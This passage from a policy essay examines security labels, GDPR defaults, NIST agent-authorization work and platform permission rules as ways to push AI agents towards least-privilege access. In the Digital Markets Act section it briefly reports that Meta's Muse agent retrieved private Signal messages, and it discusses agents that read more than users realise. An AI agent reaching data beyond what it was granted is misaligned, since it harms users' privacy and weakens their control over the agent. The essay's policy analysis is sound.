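Britain bans universal and easily guessed default passwords. Manufacturers must also publish how to report a security problem and how long they will provide updates. Violators risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, according to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*. But manufacturers declare their own compliance, and nobody else has to test the product, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications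 Infrastructure* reports that the law adopted only three of 13 recommendations. It quotes a critic who warned that companies could hide the update period on their websites, where shoppers may miss it.

The password ban is a good model for some rules on agents because it barely reduces usefulness (u) and causes users little trouble (f). A similar rule could require agents to encrypt stored passwords or refuse connections from strangers. A ban on reading email, however, would make agents much less useful to the many people who want one for that purpose.

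The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers software as well as devices. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first report due within 24 hours. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July. Many companies seem unprepared. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security company Greenbone, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

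From December 2027, the act will also require products to have secure default settings and to process only the data they need for their intended purpose. An agent that people download would normally count as a product, so these rules come close to requiring least privilege. Products already on the market are generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. That exemption should matter less for agents than for cameras, because developers keep adding functions to agents.

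### What shoppers would pay for a security label

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) tested seven labels on about 3,000 British adults. Each participant saw one kind of label and made 20 imaginary purchases of cameras, televisions, thermostats or wearables. The products varied in price, functions and whether they carried the label. The table shows how each label changed the odds that people would choose a product, averaged over the four devices.

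| Label | Odds compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Long support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 times |
| Long support, no data sharing | 5.21 times |
| Grade A | 3.56 times |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 times |
| Grade D | 2.22 times |
| Short support, data shared with others | 2.09 times |
| Grade G | 0.84 times |

Better functions were worth an average of £48 on a security camera and £148 on a television. The two best information labels were worth about as much as better functions, except on televisions. The other labels, apart from Grade G, were worth 27% to 63% as much as better functions, with an average of 40%. For a security camera that cost about £100, 40% of the £48 would be roughly £19.

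The sixth row should worry anyone designing a label for agents, because a label showing short support and data sharing doubled the odds that people would choose the product. Participants apparently took the presence of a label as a good sign, whatever was on it. Only Grade G, in red at the bottom of a familiar scale, put them off, and that effect was statistically clear only for cameras.

No money changed hands in that experiment. To make the choices feel real, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), told participants that they could win a discount coupon for a new $60 smart speaker, and that the coupon's value would depend on their answers. Participants learned only afterwards that the speaker didn't exist.

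Fifty people compared three versions of the speaker that had the same functions. They would pay $38.36 more for the version with the most protective label than for the one with the least protective, and $33.63 more than for one that disclosed nothing. Both premiums are more than half the speaker's $60 price. But this small group wanted a smart speaker and could correctly explain every item on the labels, so ordinary shoppers would probably pay much less.

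In an earlier round, Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 130 people about individual protections. Participants thought a device with no cloud storage was less risky than one that stored data without their names. Yet they would pay about $7.54 more for the version with storage, because they wanted the functions that came with it. Buyers of agents may likewise agree that an agent without inbox access is safer and still pay more for one that can read their mail.

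### Why bad products stay unlabelled

In theory, a voluntary label could identify bad products as well as good ones. If buyers assumed the worst about every unlabelled speaker, any maker whose speaker was better than the worst would gain by labelling it. Eventually only the worst speakers would lack a label. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

It depends on buyers distrusting products that come without information, but these participants assumed that such a speaker was about as secure as others on the market. In a direct comparison, they would pay $22.83 more for the speaker without information than for the one labeled as having poor practices. The gap between the other two premiums is only $4.73, so the exact amount is uncertain, but by either figure an honest label would have cost the maker of the speaker with poor practices money.

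Emami-Naeini recommends a mandatory label because companies that fear losing customers would opt out of a voluntary one, according to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023). The same would probably happen with agents. A company selling a booking agent with one reservation tool would label its access, while a company selling a broad-access agent would omit the label and let buyers assume that the agent's access was typical.

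A mandatory label also has to be short. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, had 500 people use four designs. Before trying them, people expected the most detailed labels to help most, but after comparing products they shifted towards designs that took less effort.

### Apple's labels and who lost downloads

Apple's privacy labels, which became mandatory for new apps and updates in December 2020, provide evidence from real choices. Besides the 14% fall in downloads described earlier, Bian and colleagues found that revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell 15%, also relative to the same apps on Android. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked their users as for apps that didn't. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no statistically significant loss of downloads.

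So a label can penalise companies that take a lot of data, which helps rivals that take less, even if those rivals' sales don't rise. The penalty was smaller for popular, established apps, as in the 2012 study of Android permissions. People may have found these apps hard to replace.

Apple's tracking prompt may have caused some of the fall. It arrived in April 2021, and the study's data run from January 2020 to August 2021, according to a discussant's slides on Bian and colleagues. The prompt made it harder to advertise iPhone apps to likely users, which could also have reduced downloads, especially for apps that depended on tracking. Apps received their labels at different times, which helps to separate the labels' effect from the prompt's, but the timing wasn't random. Apps didn't need a label until they were updated, and *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang,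 2022) found that developers collecting more intrusive data were strategic about their updates.

### When the labels are wrong

Developers fill in Apple's labels themselves, and the labels appear well down an app's page, as 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2025) points out. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps handled and, according to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), found that 67% of the labels were inconsistent with the app's behaviour. The 2023 paper also cites a comparison of labels with written privacy policies, which found possible discrepancies in 88% of the apps that had both.

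Some of these mistakes may be innocent, since a developer may not know what an advertising company's code does inside the app. It is harder to pass on a device's advertising number without disclosing it by accident. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, checked for this in 852 apps available on both Apple's and Google's stores by comparing each app's disclosures with what a large ad-buying platform received. About 40% of the apps passed on the number without disclosing it.

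The researchers estimate that those apps earned about 10% more advertising revenue on Apple's platform than they would have earned by following their own labels, and about 70% more on Google's. The labels of popular and highly rated apps were no more accurate than those of other apps. Brand names, one of Akerlof's remedies for hidden quality, don't help if customers never learn that a label is false.

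False labels can drive out honest sellers. In the earlier example of the silent limited-access agent, a buyer who trusts the label would pay up to $20 extra. If buyers know that 40% of such labels are false, they will pay at most $12 extra, so an honest developer whose restrictions cost $12 a user only breaks even. If 67% are false, the most they will pay falls to $6.60, and the honest developer leaves the market.

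A label without checking may therefore be worse for honest developers than no label, because it gives dishonest ones an official place to make their claim. The amount of checking needed depends on the penalty. Suppose a store removes an app for a year if it catches the app with a false label. An honest app earns $100 and a dishonest one $110. Lying stops paying when the chance of getting caught exceeds about 9%, because 91% of $110 is about $100. If lying raised earnings by 70% instead of 10%, the chance would have to exceed 41%. A fine of 4% of revenue wouldn't deter lying in either case, even if the store caught every lie.

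Access labels for agents would be easier to check than Apple's privacy labels. Apple's labels mostly describe what companies do with data after they collect it, which outsiders struggle to observe. An access label describes what an agent can reach, and the phone, mail service or bank that grants the access already has a record of it. An agent store could generate the label from those records instead of asking the developer. The label would still miss access gained indirectly, such as messages visible in a screenshot or notification.

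### Data protection by default

European law has a rule that resembles least privilege. Under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that decides how to use personal data must ensure that, by default, it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it.

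In November 2022, Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €265 million under Article 25 after people used Facebook's search and contact tools to collect the details of hundreds of millions of users. For most companies, though, the maximum fine for this kind of breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

How far Article 25 limits an agent depends on how its developer defines the agent's purpose. A flight-booking agent doesn't need a whole inbox, so giving it inbox access by default would be hard to defend. A company that describes its product as an assistant for the user's whole life could argue that it needs access to almost everything. A regulator could answer that each task is a separate purpose, and that booking a flight doesn't require the messages the assistant uses to plan a birthday.

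Even a strict reading would affect only the default setting. Users could still switch on more access, and the experiments in which people approved unnecessary requests suggest that many would. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal reasons, and it places the duty on those who decide how to use data rather than on software authors as such. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home for private errands may therefore be exempt, although the agent reads messages that include other people's data.

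### American work on agents' permissions

In the United States, the standards agency NIST is working on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Private companies generally don't have to follow its advice, but many buyers and suppliers use it as a reference.

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It plans a project to demonstrate possible solutions, which is still at an early stage. The centre has published a summary of the comments on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence",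 the US government's new name for AI) and is still asking for more comments.

Some of the technology for limiting agents' access already exists. An *access token* is a digital pass that a program presents to a service in place of a password. A broad token might give access to everything in a user's account, while a narrow one could let an agent read one calendar for an hour, and only through the service that issued it. NIST wrote in an August blog post that organisations can issue narrow tokens today. It also warned that newer systems don't automatically solve the problem, because organisations may keep granting broad rights based on a person's role.

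In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. In late October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already called least privilege critical for agents in May.

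None of this requires developers to take less access, but it could still help limited-access agents. If there were shared standards for narrow tokens, developers would not have to build separate controls for every service, and a store or an insurer would have a standard to check agents against.

### What email and phone platforms allow

For now, the companies that provide email services and phones have more influence over agents' access than any regulator. They decide which permissions exist, so an agent can limit its access only as far as those permissions allow.

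Google Drive lets developers request access to just the files a user selects. Gmail has separate permissions for sending and reading messages, but none for reading only messages from airlines. An agent that needs one flight confirmation may therefore have to request access to the whole mailbox, even if its developer would prefer less.

Google makes broad access more expensive. It tells developers to request the narrowest permission that works. Developers who want to read whole mailboxes and handle the contents on their own servers must regularly pass an outside security assessment. A small company with a booking agent can avoid that expense by not requesting access to the inbox. But a company that does request it faces the same assessment whether or not it needs the mail.

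Apple and Google have stricter rules for text messages on phones. Apple gives other companies' apps no general way to read them. In Google's app store, an app usually has to be the user's default app for texts, calls or assistance before it can request access to them. This excludes most apps, but the user's default assistant, often the one that came with the phone, can still request access.

Mail services and phone makers increasingly offer their own agents. Google controls what outside agents can read in Gmail and also sells Gemini, which can search a user's Gmail. A limit that applies only to outside agents would favour Gemini.

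### Competition law pulls the other way

The EU's Digital Markets Act tries to prevent that. Article 6(7) requires the companies that control the largest operating systems to give other developers free and effective access to the same features their own services use. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI companies access to the Android features available to Gemini.

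Apple has argued that such duties endanger users. In December 2024, it reported that Meta had made 15 requests for access to Apple's technology, and warned that granting them all could let Meta read every message and email on a person's device. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse to avoid competition. Both companies had money at stake, and each had a point. Meta's Muse agent later retrieved private Signal messages on Android, which supports Apple's concern. But if a phone maker blocks rival assistants and gives its own full access, its own assistant can still read users' messages.

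The law lets a platform take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. This exception applies most clearly to a rival agent that could damage the operating system, and less clearly to one that works as intended but reads more than its user realises.

Opening these features can make it harder for limited-access agents to compete. If Gemini can read the screen and every rival gains the same right, rivals will be under pressure to use it. Users can then choose among several broad-access agents, which may lower prices and improve quality without giving anyone a reason to take less access.

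### Equal limits and what they would cost

Article 6(7) requires access to be equal but not unlimited. If a phone maker stopped its own assistant from reading messages without permission for each task, it could apply the same limit to every rival without favouring itself. Privacy rules and competition rules would then support the same outcome.

To be equal in practice, the limit would have to apply to the data wherever it is stored. Otherwise, a phone maker that also runs the user's mail service could obey the rule on the phone and read the same mail on its servers. The permission messages would need the same wording for every agent, which Apple's tracking prompt lacked. An outside auditor would also have to inspect the platform's own assistant, because it is part of the operating system and other companies can't see everything it does.

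The cost to users depends on how strict the limit is and how much they use email. In an invented example, one user needs an agent to open an email once a month, a convenience worth $10 a year. Another has the agent handle email ten times a day on 250 days a year, which is worth $200 a year. Each permission prompt takes five seconds, and the users' time is worth $30 an hour.

| Limit on every agent | Yearly cost to the occasional user | Yearly cost to the heavy user |
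|---|---|---|
| No agent may read messages | $10 | $200 |
| Agents must ask for each task | $0.50 | $104 |
| Agents must ask once, and the permission lasts | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

A complete ban would most hurt the people who benefit most from their agents. Asking for permission for each task suits occasional users, but heavy users would soon approve every request without reading it. A lasting permission takes almost no time, but once granted it gives almost no protection, even during the many hours when the agent doesn't need email.

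A platform could make single-task access the default and let users choose lasting access in the settings. The heavy user would then spend a minute changing the setting instead of three and a half hours a year answering prompts, and the occasional user would keep single-task access without doing anything. Developers of broad-access agents would still have a reason to push everyone towards lasting access, so the rule would also have to stop them from refusing a simple booking to anyone who declined it.

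Equal limits could also slow useful products. A platform that has to offer every new function to rivals at the same time may release it later or keep it out of Europe. Apple says it has held back several iPhone features there because of the Digital Markets Act. And if one company's assistant protects messages better than its rivals do, a rule that treats them alike would stop its users from granting access that might be safe. Regulators could instead set one security test for lasting access and let any agent that passes request it, though a small developer would find the test harder to afford than the phone maker would.
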